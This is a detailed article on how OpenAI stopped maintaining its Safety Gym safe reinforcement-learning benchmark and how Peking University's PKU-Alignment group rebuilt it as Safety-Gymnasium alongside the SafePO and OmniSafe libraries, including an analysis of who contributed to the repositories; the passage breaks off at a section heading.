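# University groups that take over safety benchmarks abandoned by AI labs

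## Safety Gym and how OpenAI left it

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks for testing whether a software agent can learn by trial and error without doing too much damage along the way. The AI company OpenAI released it in November 2019, later labelled the code as archived, and stopped fixing it. In 2023 PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, published a replacement called Safety-Gymnasium. What the company left behind, and its condition, partly determine why academics take on this upkeep, what they gain from it and what their students give up to do it.

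### Reward, cost and a limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment, which is a simulated task. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds a second number, the cost, which the environment returns when the agent does something unsafe. The agent must then earn reward while keeping the cost within a limit. A benchmark is a fixed set of environments and scoring rules that researchers use to compare algorithms.

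In one of Safety Gym's easier environments, a small robot has to reach a goal, marked by a green circle, on a floor with flat patches called hazards, which it can drive across. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal moves somewhere else. The cost is 1 for each step the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random with every episode, so the robot can't rely on a memorised route.

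Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied the release, proposed that the field settle on one formal model for such problems, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the form they used for their experiments it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

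Here π is the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose its actions; r and c are the reward and cost at each step; E is the average over many episodes; and d is the cost threshold. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps and set d to 25. A robot in the hazard task therefore counts as safe if it spends an average of no more than 25 steps per episode inside a hazard, even if it goes well over that in single episodes. Safety Gym supplies the costs but researchers choose d, so the same agent can count as safe in one paper and unsafe in another, even on the same task.

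A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed fine from the reward for every unsafe step. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the flaw in this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Algorithms that adjust the fine this way are called Lagrangian methods.

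Someone still has to write the cost function, and an agent can obey a badly written one perfectly and do harm anyway. Ray and colleagues answered this objection by saying that researchers could in future learn cost functions from human feedback, as they already do with reward functions. The costs in Safety Gym, however, are hand-written rules about touching or entering things, so a good score there means that an agent can keep to a known limit, whether or not the limit is a good one.

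### The release of November 2019

OpenAI built Safety Gym to make methods for safe exploration (learning without dangerous mistakes along the way) easier to compare, because papers had been using different environments and evaluation procedures. It runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and includes three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk first. Each robot can be assigned to reach a goal, press whichever button lights up, or push a box to a goal. Besides hazards, the things to avoid include fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

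The release post gives two levels of difficulty for each task and the paper gives three. Both counts are defensible because level 0 contains nothing unsafe and only lets researchers check whether an agent can do the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 add unsafe elements, with many more in level 2. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, 18 of which have constraints.

OpenAI published its algorithms separately, as Safety Starter Agents. *safety-starter-agents*, a summary page on the repository-tracking site SourcePulse, lists PPO and TRPO, two standard methods that ignore safety constraints; a Lagrangian version of each; and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam had introduced with other colleagues in 2017. The package also contains scripts for repeating the paper's experiments, but users have to install Safety Gym separately. OpenAI has since archived the package,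 as it did Safety Gym.

In the first results, Ray and colleagues scored each method relative to plain PPO, averaged over the 18 constrained environments. PPO-Lagrangian got 24% of PPO's reward with under 3% of its excess cost. CPO got 78% of the reward but 59% of the excess cost, which places it below any agent that meets the cost limit under the paper's ranking rule. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian mostly kept the robot within the limit, but its average reward was zero to the precision reported. The exact figures deserve little weight because the experiments used three random seeds per environment and hand-tuned settings. Still, neither method combined high reward with low excess cost, so researchers had a reason to keep using the benchmark.

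The recommended scores also tied later work to this particular code, because they divide each result by figures from OpenAI's own PPO runs. Anyone who rebuilds the environments with slightly different physics has to produce new reference figures or accept that their scores can't be compared with those in older papers.

OpenAI gave no sign in its release post that Safety Gym was a one-off project. It named the three open problems it was most interested in, starting with better performance on the existing environments, and suggested that governments might one day use measurements like Safety Gym's in safety standards. The post ended by inviting readers to apply for a job working on safe exploration.

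### An archive notice, silence and a dead dependency

Maintaining released code means fixing bugs, answering users and updating its dependencies, the other packages it needs. Safety Gym's code is on the hosting site GitHub, where anyone can report a problem (an "issue") or propose a change (a "pull request"), but only people with the owner's permission can accept a change. "Abandonment" can mean that the owner announced the end of maintenance, that the owner stopped responding, or that a dependency stopped working. All three happened to Safety Gym, at different times.

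The notice is one undated line at the top of the README, the project's front page: "Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)". It appears in a copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, alongside repository data from February 2024. SourcePulse's *safety-gym* still listed the project as archived in March 2026. Further down the same README, the authors warned that they would treat bug fixes for camera input as low priority. They would have had no reason to rank fixes if they expected to make none, so the notice was probably added later, though it is unclear how much later.

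Labeling a project "Archive" in its README does not make the repository read-only. GitHub has a separate setting for that, and OpenAI had not used it for Safety Gym as of May 2024. The project's *Issues* page still had a button for new reports, and a user had filed one on 8 April. In May 2026, OpenAI did make some of its old reinforcement-learning code read-only. This included *Gym Retro*, a package that turns video games into environments, which became read-only on 29 May, although its README still lists the project as receiving bug fixes and minor updates. It is not established whether Safety Gym also became read-only that month.

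The date of Safety Gym's last update almost certainly doesn't mean that OpenAI maintained it for more than three years. Ecosyste.ms dates the last push, or upload of changes, to 2 April 2023, but it also lists a push to box2d-py, an unrelated OpenAI package, about nine minutes later. A directory of *openai repositories* gives the same day for the last commit, or recorded change, to Jukebox, the company's music generator. Somebody seems to have made a change across many repositories that Sunday.

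Users' issues and pull requests are consistent with that reading. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/safety-gym issues and pull requests* has 22 entries, 17 of them open. It gives ages instead of dates, but it lists the report of 8 April 2024 as ten months old, so the list dates from about February 2025. (The February 2024 record has 16 open entries. Two later reports, and the absence of number 20 from the later list, would account for the difference.) In one pull request, from around the turn of 2023, a user offered to update Safety Gym for newer versions of two of its dependencies. That request was still open two years later, despite the April push.

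One of those two dependencies was mujoco-py, OpenAI's package for using MuJoCo from Python, and Safety Gym cannot run without it. OpenAI now labels mujoco-py "Deprecated" on GitHub and sends new users to the official MuJoCo bindings, the equivalent package from the simulator's own developers. Sources differ on when OpenAI stopped maintaining it. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that updates and support stopped after 2021, but Ecosyste.ms records a last push on 10 December 2023, with 427 issues open, and a switch to read-only between 10 and 30 May 2026. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Projects*, the latest release was more than four years old in June 2026, so it came out no later than the first half of 2022. Most users install releases, and OpenAI never put its December 2023 changes in one, so for practical purposes the date in *Safety-Gymnasium* is about right.

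MuJoCo itself is still maintained. Google DeepMind released *mujoco 4.0.1* (2026), the latest version of the official bindings, on 11 November 2026. But Safety Gym's code was written to use the connector, which is no longer maintained.

### What a later user met

The installation steps in Safety Gym's README were to install MuJoCo and mujoco-py, download Safety Gym and run one command. The first step was the hard one because mujoco-py, unlike most Python packages, contains code that the user's own machine has to compile and link to a copy of MuJoCo. This required extra graphics libraries on Linux and sometimes a compiler other than Apple's on a Mac. OpenAI had dropped Windows support. Ji and colleagues complained that the package needed particular versions of GCC, a widely used compiler. Older versions of mujoco-py also do not work with version 3 or later of Cython, which translates Python-like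 code into C, according to Farama Foundation's *Installation* guide for a related set of robot environments. According to PyTorch's documentation, mujoco-py does some of its building when a script first imports it, so an installation can seem to have worked until the user tries to run an experiment.

Six of the 22 entries on the Safety Gym list are about installing the package or building mujoco-py, and another five are about environments that would not load or start. People whose installation works do not file reports, so these counts don't show how often it failed. The first report of a failed mujoco-py build is from 25 December 2019, five weeks after the release, and it drew twelve comments, the most of any entry. Another user reported a failed build in December 2021. Installation was hard from the beginning, while OpenAI was presumably still paying attention. OpenAI later neglected the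 package, and nobody fixed the problem as compilers and operating systems changed.

Many people still use mujoco-py despite its drawbacks. The registry recorded 20,650 downloads in a single month of 2026, although an unknown share came from automated systems.

Someone who wanted a working Safety Gym had two options. The first was to patch a private copy, which the MIT licence allows, and keep patching it as more of mujoco-py stopped working. The second was to reimplement the benchmark by writing new code that reproduces its tasks. Reimplementation takes more work at the start but removes the dependency on the unmaintained mujoco-py. The Peking University group chose this option and connected Safety-Gymnasium directly to MuJoCo.

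Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind closed a safety project, AI Safety Gridworlds, its 2017 suite of small grid-based tasks that illustrate safety problems. It made the project read-only on 21 July 2023, according to the banner on the project's *Issues* page.

### Why OpenAI stopped

No public statement by OpenAI about its reasons is known. Everything below is inference.

OpenAI probably stopped maintaining Safety Gym because it was the code for a paper that was already out, and the group behind it was small. Research code often gets little attention after the paper is published, and Safety Gym's README describes itself as a supplement to the paper, referring readers there for most of the conceptual details. Alex Ray, the paper's first author, is also listed as a contributor to mujoco-py, Safety Gym's main dependency, which OpenAI's robotics team maintained. If the two projects relied on some of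 the same people, a change in those people's work could have stopped both.

The only remark from the time about whether this kind of repair was worth doing concerns Gym, OpenAI's general library of environments, whose interface Safety Gym used. In a GitHub discussion about Gym's own MuJoCo problems, a maintainer recalled an earlier decision that fixing everything MuJoCo 2.0 had broken was not worth the investment. Repairing Safety Gym would probably have been no easier to justify, since fewer users would have benefited, but nobody at OpenAI is on record as having made that assessment.

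The Farama Foundation took over maintenance of Gym under the name Gymnasium. There is no record of OpenAI arranging a similar handover for Safety Gym.

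## What the Peking University group rebuilt and the reasons it gave

Yaodong Yang heads PKU-Alignment, part of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He is the corresponding author of the Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe papers. On GitHub, PKU-Alignment now describes its main work as making large language models safer, but three of the four projects at the top of its page are Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe. The fourth, Safe RLHF, applies safe RL to language models.

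### The group's safe RL before 2023

Yang was working on safe RL at least two years before his group replaced Safety Gym with Safety-Gymnasium. In 2021 he, Shangding Gu and seven others wrote *Multi-agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, about training several agents at once under safety constraints. They complained that few solutions existed and that researchers had no shared test environment, so they proposed two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and built two benchmark suites to test them, one of which uses MuJoCo.

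In 2022 Yang co-wrote a review of safe-RL methods. That year Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai, who later worked on Safety-Gymnasium, co-wrote a paper on a new safe-RL algorithm, Constrained Update Projection (CUP). The repository for SafePO, the group's first library of algorithms, dates from 5 June 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Policy Optimization*. In an early version of OmniSafe, the group's second library, Safety-Gymnasium was a folder that users installed along with the algorithms. The group therefore probably built the new environments for its own experiments at first and made them a separate product later.

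A copy of OmniSafe is also on GitHub under the account PKU-MARL. MARL usually stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so PKU-Alignment is probably a newer name for a team that started in that field.

### Rebuilding the environments

The group started from Safety Gym's tasks and replaced the code that ran them, including mujoco-py. Safety Gym needed version 2.0.2.7 of that package. Ji and colleagues pointed out that this version dates from October 2019, a month before Safety Gym itself.

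Switching to MuJoCo's official bindings sped up image rendering. Ji and colleagues complained that mujoco-py's rendering, which uses the OpenGL graphics library, was slow on servers without a display, where labs commonly run long experiments. They reported that Safety-Gymnasium renders images twice as fast on an ordinary processor.

The group also adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car, the two simplest robots, to reduce how much they shook as they moved. This seems to conflict with the early OmniSafe README, in which the developers wrote that they had carefully tested the new environments and confirmed that the dynamics parameters were the same as in the original. They may have changed the robots afterwards. The group ran PPO again to get new reference figures instead of using OpenAI's.

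In an appendix, Ji and colleagues listed four faults in Safety Gym, including three in its sensors and dependencies. A simulated distance sensor, the "natural lidar", could not detect objects close to the ground. Safety Gym also required an old version of the numerical package NumPy that caused errors, and it gave the range of every sensor reading as minus infinity to infinity, which the group called misleading but harmless.

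The fourth complaint, about cost, is more a disagreement over design than a bug. By default, Safety Gym reports a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens in a step and 0 if not, so nudging a vase receives the same cost as sending it flying. Ji and colleagues argued that this discards information an algorithm could learn from. However, the Safety Gym code they reproduced shows that users could switch this setting off. The default is also easier to interpret, because a threshold of 25 means 25 unsafe steps, while with graded costs it could mean many light touches or a few hard ones.

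The group kept the simple rule in many of its own additions. In the velocity tasks, for example, a robot such as a simulated ant or humanoid earns reward for running fast and pays a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. (In the main text of the paper, Ji and colleagues instead describe this cost as the speed itself. Their results fit the simple rule better, since no agent's cost in these tasks goes above 1,000, the usual number of steps in an episode.)

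The velocity tasks were not a new idea. Safe-RL researchers already used them widely, but they worked out the cost for themselves from the simulator's output, because no official library existed. The group put them into a standard package. It did the same for Circle, another task already in circulation, in which a robot earns reward for running round a circle but must not cross two walls that cut off part of it:

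$$R = \frac{v_y x - v_x y}{1 + \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - d\right|} \qquad\qquad C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |x| > x_{\lim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x and y are the robot's position, v is its velocity, d is the radius of the circle and x_lim is the distance from the centre to each wall. The top of the fraction is large when the robot moves quickly round the centre, and the bottom grows as the robot strays from the circle. An agent trained only to maximise reward follows the circle and breaks the limit on every lap, while a safe agent has to run straight along each wall where the circle would take it past the limit.

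The group also added two robots. Racecar steers with its front wheels, like a real car, and Ant has four legs with eight motors. Safety-Gymnasium has 60 navigation environments, one for each combination of four tasks, three levels and five robots, while Safety Gym had 27 environments in total.

Three further additions go well beyond anything in Safety Gym:

- In the vision tasks, the agent has to work from camera images of a building site or a racetrack. Safety Gym could produce images too, but only of simple geometric shapes.
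- In the multi-agent tasks, several agents share one body. Two agents might each control two of Ant's legs, for example, and have to run together without breaking the speed limit.
- The robot-hand tasks run on Isaac Gym, a simulator from the chip company Nvidia that runs many copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. Two hands throw and catch an object, and the agent pays a cost if a joint in one forefinger bends too far. In the simplest version the joint can move 20 degrees to either side but only 10 are safe.

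Finally, the group reduced installation to a single command, `pip install safety-gymnasium`. The command doesn't install versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0, which have updated vision and Isaac Gym tasks. They were too large for the public registry of Python packages, so Ji and colleagues asked users to download them by hand. The package also requires exact versions of its dependencies, including MuJoCo 2.3.0, and it didn't support Python 3.11 because of a conflict with one of them. Fixed versions help keep results reproducible, but they also contributed to Safety Gym's problems.

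### One step in the old and new interfaces

The change that most affects users' code is in what an environment returns after each action. Suppose Point is on the last of an episode's 1,000 steps. It moves a little closer to the goal, earning a reward of 0.02, and ends up in a hazard.

| | Safety Gym (four values) | Safety-Gymnasium (six values) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | sensor readings | sensor readings |
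| Reward | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cost | no separate value | 1 |
| End of episode | done: yes | terminated: no; truncated: yes |
| Extra information | includes "cost: 1" | other details |

The old interface puts the cost in a dictionary of extra information, alongside details that most programs ignore, so a standard algorithm can run without reading it. The new interface returns the cost as a separate value, and a program not written to handle it stops with an error.

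Gym introduced the split between "terminated" and "truncated" when it changed its interface in version 0.26. The split matters because algorithms estimate how much reward and cost are still to come. Neither is left to collect once the robot reaches a true end state, but when time runs out, as here, the robot would have gone on collecting both. An algorithm that treats the two cases alike learns the wrong estimate.

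The group added the separate cost value itself. Gymnasium, Gym's successor, returns five values and would leave the cost in the info dictionary, so ordinary Gymnasium tools do not work with Safety-Gymnasium's six. The group therefore wrote converters in both directions and published a second, five-value version of every environment. This adds code to maintain, but the separate value makes the cost hard to overlook.

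### SafePO and the benchmark results

Researchers also needed algorithms to run in these environments. Ji and colleagues published SafePO with Safety-Gymnasium and say it contains 16 algorithms. Ten handle constraints, while the other six, including PPO, ignore safety and are there for comparison. Members of the group had co-written the original papers for at least four of the 16: CUP, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and HAPPO, a multi-agent method without constraints.

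The group checked its code against the original papers and, where widely accepted public versions existed, compared it with them line by line. It then ran SafePO alongside other implementations, including OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, in ten environments and divided the average reward by the average cost. SafePO's version of PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.64 and OpenAI's scored 0.41. Ji and colleagues concluded that SafePO was at least as good as the alternatives.

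That ratio is a poor measure of safe RL because it keeps improving as costs fall, even when an agent is already within its limit. The individual results are less favorable to SafePO. Four of the ten environments are navigation tasks of the kind in Safety Gym. OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the threshold in all four, while SafePO's version did so in only two. OpenAI's version also earned more reward in three of the four. SafePO's advantage came from the velocity tasks, which OpenAI had not included in Safety Gym. Small differences mean little because the group used only a few random seeds, but the comparison still doesn't show that the new code was better at the old tasks.

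For the main benchmark, the group used 54 environments: 40 navigation tasks, six velocity tasks for single agents and eight for multiple agents. The published results cover 13 of the 16 algorithms, leaving out three that do not account for safety. The group also released vision and robot-hand environments, but the paper includes no results for them.

Safe RL worked well on the velocity tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% compared with plain PPO and reduced the reward by 45%. Ji and colleagues wrote that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the threshold on these tasks, but this is true only of the average over all six. On the humanoid robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 59.85 against a threshold of 25.

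Navigation was much harder, and results depended heavily on the task. With the Point robot on the first constrained level of the Goal task, the Lagrangian version of TRPO met the threshold and earned 72% of PPO's reward. On the same level of the Button task, no constrained algorithm both met the threshold and earned more than a tenth of PPO's reward with any of the five robots. OpenAI's 2019 results had left open how to combine high reward with low cost, and four years later the problem was still unsolved on Button, one of Safety Gym's three original tasks.

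The group also compared how steadily the algorithms learned. A Lagrangian method raises its penalty after the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowers it once the agent becomes too cautious, so the cost swings up and down. PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung noticeably more than CPO's. CPPO-PID, a variant that also accounts for how long the cost has been too high and how fast it is changing, swung less for about the same reward. The SafePO developers add in their documentation that CPO, though steadier, breaks the limit more often.

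One result went against the group's own earlier work. In their 2021 paper, Yang and his co-authors wrote that MACPO was theoretically guaranteed to satisfy its constraints at every step of training, and reported that both MACPO and their simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, consistently did so in experiments. On the new benchmark's eight multi-agent tasks, MACPO met the threshold in four and MAPPO-Lagrangian in seven. The tasks differ from those of 2021, and the guarantee depends on assumptions that practical code only approximates. But the group published results that made its more elaborate method look worse than its simpler one, which is some evidence that it didn't design the benchmark to show off its own algorithms.

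### OmniSafe, and why the group kept two libraries

OmniSafe is larger than SafePO and is meant to be a general toolkit. The first version of its paper, *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), lists 33 algorithms. Most belong to one of four families, which differ in where the agent's experience comes from. On-policy algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done. Off-policy algorithms also reuse older experience. Model-based algorithms learn to predict the environment and plan or practise using their predictions. Offline algorithms learn entirely from recorded data. The remaining algorithms change the CMDP itself.

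The list included two model-based algorithms that weren't finished. In a later copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, they still have empty boxes next to them, while the finished algorithms have ticks.

The design separates the algorithm from everything around it. A wrapper handles routine adjustments to the environment, such as rescaling an action or restarting an episode. An adapter prepares the data in the form a particular kind of algorithm needs. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Sauté RL, a method that adds safety information to what the agent observes so the agent can tell how much of its safety budget is left. Someone switching from a standard CMDP to this version has to replace the adapter but can keep most of the other code.

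OmniSafe can also train in parallel. Each of several processes runs its own copies of the environment and calculates a change to the policy. The processes then combine their changes and continue from the same updated policy. In *Efficiency*, OmniSafe's developers timed one round of 20,000 steps of PPO-Lagrangian with a small neural network. OmniSafe took 10.6 seconds, SafePO 15.9 and OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents 51.6. OmniSafe had two agents collecting data at once, and both of the group's libraries used a graphics card, which OpenAI's code could not. The times therefore fairly measure what a user with that machine would experience, but they don't show that OmniSafe's underlying code is five times as efficient as OpenAI's.

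The group did more to make OmniSafe dependable than is usual for research code. According to OmniSafe's *Features*, automated tests cover 97% of the code and two reviewers must approve each change. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* provides default settings, training logs and raw data for those algorithms, along with scripts for repeating the benchmark. The developers also promised to answer questions on GitHub within two or three working days.

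None of these documents directly explains why the group kept both libraries, but the most likely reason is that they suit different users. SafePO's *Safe Policy Optimization* explains that each algorithm is in a single file so that readers can understand it without searching the whole library, and that the developers accepted repeated code as a result. In OmniSafe, algorithms share as much code as possible, so someone who already knows the basic method only has to read the function that PPO changes. A student who wants to see how CPO works may prefer SafePO, and a researcher running many experiments may prefer OmniSafe.

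The distinction is less clear in practice. In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues also recommend SafePO because new algorithms can inherit code from old ones, even though the single-file style is supposed to give that up. In its own comparison table, the group marks SafePO as lacking a tutorial, a command-line tool and support for custom environments, all of which OmniSafe has. History probably mattered too, because SafePO came first and the group had tied it to the Safety-Gymnasium paper.

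### The reasons the group gave

The most practical reason was that Safety Gym was hard to install. Ji and colleagues called it cumbersome and wrote that they wanted everyone to be able to focus on designing algorithms. This is their best-supported reason, because people unconnected to the group had been reporting installation failures to OpenAI since 2019.

The group also worried about relying on software that was no longer maintained. Besides mujoco-py, it pointed to TensorFlow 1, the outdated machine-learning library on which OpenAI had built Safety Starter Agents. In the 2024 paper, Ji and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had neither updated nor maintained those agents since their release. The group tried to avoid the same problem in its own software. In OmniSafe's *Introduction*, the developers list "long-lived" as a design principle and explain that they use few outside packages because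 changes in those packages can shorten a project's life. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *About Safe RL* likewise lists fewer dependencies as a feature.

Ji and colleagues also argued that there was a "notable dearth" of simulation environments for safe RL, and they described Safety Gym's visual scenes as simplistic. They acknowledged several alternatives, including the robot-control suite safe-control-gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. A reader could fairly object that safe RL had a number of environments by 2023, though it lacked a single package that contained the popular ones and still worked.

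The group also said it built its algorithm libraries because many safe-RL papers had been published without code. The OmniSafe developers wrote that researchers therefore struggled with incorrect implementations and unfair comparisons. SafePO's table of algorithms supports the complaint about missing code. It lists no official code for RCPO or for CPO, by far the most cited safe-RL method in the table. The official code for a third algorithm, PCPO, was in Theano, a machine-learning library whose original developers had stopped work on it years earlier.

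Lastly, the group presented the project as a service to the field, most clearly in a footnote to the Safety-Gymnasium paper's first comparison with Safety Gym. "Again, we have no intention of attacking Safety Gym", Ji and colleagues wrote. They then credited it as an inspiration and said they hoped their work would give something back to the RL community. The "again" is odd, since they had not said this earlier in the paper. It may be left over from an exchange with reviewers who found the criticism too harsh, though that is a guess.

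The footnote also shows why replacing a well-known benchmark is awkward. A group has to point out enough faults in the original to justify a replacement, but the replacement is valuable largely because people already know and trust the original. Ji and colleagues wrote that Safety-Gymnasium "inherits and expands" Safety Gym's tasks, and they kept the names of its robots and obstacles.

### Repair or a new product

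The group could have made Safety Gym work again just by replacing mujoco-py, fixing the sensor and updating the interface. Installation trouble and dead dependencies are good reasons for those repairs, but they don't explain why the group added racetracks, robot hands and 33 algorithms.

The missing tasks and missing code do explain the larger project. Two of the group's additions extended work it already had. The multi-agent tasks continued a line of work that Yang and his co-authors began in 2021, and the robot hands came from Bi-DexHands, a set of two-handed manipulation tasks that Yang had co-written a paper about in 2022. The gaps were real, but researchers with other interests would probably have found different ones. The vision tasks were less directly connected to the group's earlier work.

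A repair alone would also have been hard to turn into a paper, because conference reviewers generally look for something new, and getting 27 old environments working again is useful but not new. That would have given the group a reason to expand the project even if it only needed the repair itself. The early version of OmniSafe is weak evidence that the extras weren't an afterthought, because its developers were already advertising vision tasks and more than 25 algorithms when Safety-Gymnasium was still a folder inside it. They may still have had a paper in mind from the start.

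Almost anyone who releases free software could give service to the field as a reason, so it does not help distinguish a small repair from a large new product.

All of these reasons come from papers and documentation, whose authors were trying to persuade reviewers to accept the work and users to try it. Someone who built a benchmark mainly to finish a degree, win a grant or become better known would still write an introduction about gaps in the field. Several of the stated reasons are clearly true, but they may not be why the developers started. An interview or talk in which the developers discuss this might show more. None is known in Chinese or English, though one could well exist on a Chinese platform.

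In its acknowledgements, the group thanks the National Key R&D Program of China and Beijing's science and technology commission for supporting Safety-Gymnasium. For OmniSafe, it thanks the commission again, along with the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a programme for young scientists. It gives only the grant numbers, so it is unclear whether any of these funders asked for software.

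## What the repositories record about who did the work

The group explained in its papers why it rebuilt Safety Gym. GitHub's records are better evidence of who did the work, because every commit, release, issue and pull request carries an account name and a date. The records show what people did in public, but readers have to infer why they did it and how many hours it took.

### Six people, one of them far ahead

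An early snapshot of Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium repository, from its first year, contains 65 commits under nine names. Two of the names are bots. Borong Zhang, the paper's second author, appears twice because of a second email address. That leaves six people. Zhang made 38 of the commits, 37 of them under one address. Jiaming Ji, the first author, and Xuehai Pan made nine each, Jiayi Zhou four, Weidong Huang two and Ruiyang Sun one. (The group's changelogs match most of the account names to people.)

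Ecosyste.ms, which compiled the snapshot, also gives a concentration score, which is one minus the most active account's share of the commits:

$$1 - \frac{37}{65} \approx 0.43$$

The score is 0 if one account made every commit and approaches 1 as the work spreads over many people. Counting both of Zhang's addresses lowers the score slightly, to 0.42. The Farama Foundation's robot environments score 0.77, with 273 commits from 29 contributors, according to a copy of Ecosyste.ms' *gymnasium-robotics* from two to three years after the environments' first release.

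If Zhang had left in 2023, the project would have lost the person who made 60% of its human commits, and the next most active people had made about a quarter as many. It could still have published new versions, since four accounts have permission to upload the package and Ji had already handled several releases. But someone who knew the environment code much less well would have had to learn it. The score can't show whether Zhang left, because it measures accumulated history. If Zhang had left at the end of that year, the score would have stayed at about 0.43 until someone else did substantial work.

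The amount of work in a commit also varies widely. By February 2025, Safety-Gymnasium had 70 commits and 65 merged pull requests, and OmniSafe had 189 commits and 187 merged pull requests. These similar totals suggest that the group usually combined each pull request into a single commit, whatever its size. In OmniSafe, pull request 211, which fixed a small typo in the README, and pull request 212, which added model-based algorithms, probably count as one commit each.

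The snapshot also leaves out the start of the project. The group created the Safety-Gymnasium repository on 27 January 2023 but had been developing the environments inside OmniSafe before that. According to the changelog Ji and colleagues kept there, Zhang added the circle and run tasks in December 2022, the Racecar robot in early January and Ant about two weeks later. Including this work would probably raise Zhang's share.

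Neither record shows who replaced mujoco-py, the most important step, because even the changelog starts too late. In its first entries, for the week of 20 November 2022, Ji added camera input and new display modes to something already called `safety_gym_v2`, so the group had at least a draft of the rebuilt environments by then.

### Twelve releases in seven months

Safety-Gymnasium's twelve releases all date from 2023. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium* dates the last, version 1.2.0, to 22 August, less than seven months after the group created the repository. The repository still had twelve releases in the second half of 2025.

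Ji published the first five releases of Safety-Gymnasium and Zhang the other seven, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*. After the initial versions, Ji's releases were mostly repairs. One fixed a component that restarted episodes without passing on the cost, and another fixed a random-seed error on Windows. Zhang's mostly added features. Version 0.4.0 added Doggo, one of Safety Gym's three original robots, which the replacement had lacked for its first few months. Version 1.0.0 introduced the vision, multi-agent and Isaac Gym tasks, and the last two releases extended them.

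On an early release page, Ji and colleagues listed four plans: vision environments, more robots, testing on different versions of Python, and testing on Windows and Mac. They delivered the new environments and robots within months. They made less progress on compatibility, and in the second half of 2025 the README still carried a warning that Safety-Gymnasium did not support Python 3.11, which came out in 2022. This may be because compatibility tests, unlike new environments, usually can't go into a paper, though a small team could also have run out of time.

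It is less clear whether the latest versions of Ji and colleagues' package ever reached PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The developers described 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 as too large for it, but a tracker's list of PyPI versions includes 1.2.0 and a version 1.2.1, dated 24 August 2023. In 2026, PyPI's own page for the package offered version 1.0.0. The group may have uploaded the later versions and then withdrawn them. The one-line installation command apparently still installs 1.0.0.

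### OmniSafe passed from several people to one

OmniSafe had 189 commits by 18 February 2025, the latest about four months old. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe* shows at most 35 commits for 2022 and at most 35 for 2024, but omits 2023. That leaves at least 119 commits, more than three fifths of the total, for 2023. Even so, OmniSafe remained active for longer than Safety-Gymnasium did.

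Its last full release is version 0.5.0. RepositoryStats dates this to 27 May 2023, while Safety, a service that checks Python packages for security flaws, gives 4 May 2024 and also lists a later test version, 0.5.1b0. The group may have put the release on GitHub a year before uploading it to PyPI. If the version dates from May 2023, it would lack everything the group added over the following year, including support for the driving simulator MetaDrive. The group also withdrew two early versions, 0.1.0 and 0.2.0, from PyPI, citing "some inevitable bugs" for both.

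Judging by the changelogs, members specialised at first. Huang worked on the model-based algorithms and Sun on the offline ones. Zhou wrote other algorithms and much of the documentation. Pan handled packaging and the automated code-style checks. Ji reorganised files, reviewed others' changes and published updates.

The pull request table combines Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium issue stats* and *GitHub / OmniSafeAI / omnisafe issue stats* with a count from its *GitHub / PKU-Alignment/omnisafe issues and pull requests*. Dates are approximate, and the figures for spring 2023 leave out most of OmniSafe's earlier pull requests.

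| Pull requests opened by | Safety-Gymnasium, to mid-2024 | OmniSafe, spring 2023 | OmniSafe, May 2023 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borong Zhang | 38 | 15 | 2 |
| Jiayi Zhou | 5 | 16 | 33 |
| Jiaming Ji | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Other known group members | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Anyone else | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Bots | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 68 | 57 | 48 |

In spring 2023, Zhou, Zhang and Ji contributed about equally to OmniSafe. Over the next year, Zhou opened 69% of the pull requests and the rest of the known team opened 8%. At least seven people knew the code from working on it, but by 2024 Zhou was doing most of the work.

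Outside help grew as the team's involvement narrowed, but most of it was small or unfinished. One contributor, whose GitHub profile lists them as a doctoral student at South China University of Technology, sent five of the eleven outside pull requests. All five corrected documentation, including a wrong formula and a missing symbol. Two other people sent four, mostly for a new algorithm called Decision Diffuser, and two of those four were still open in May 2024.

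### Which of them were students

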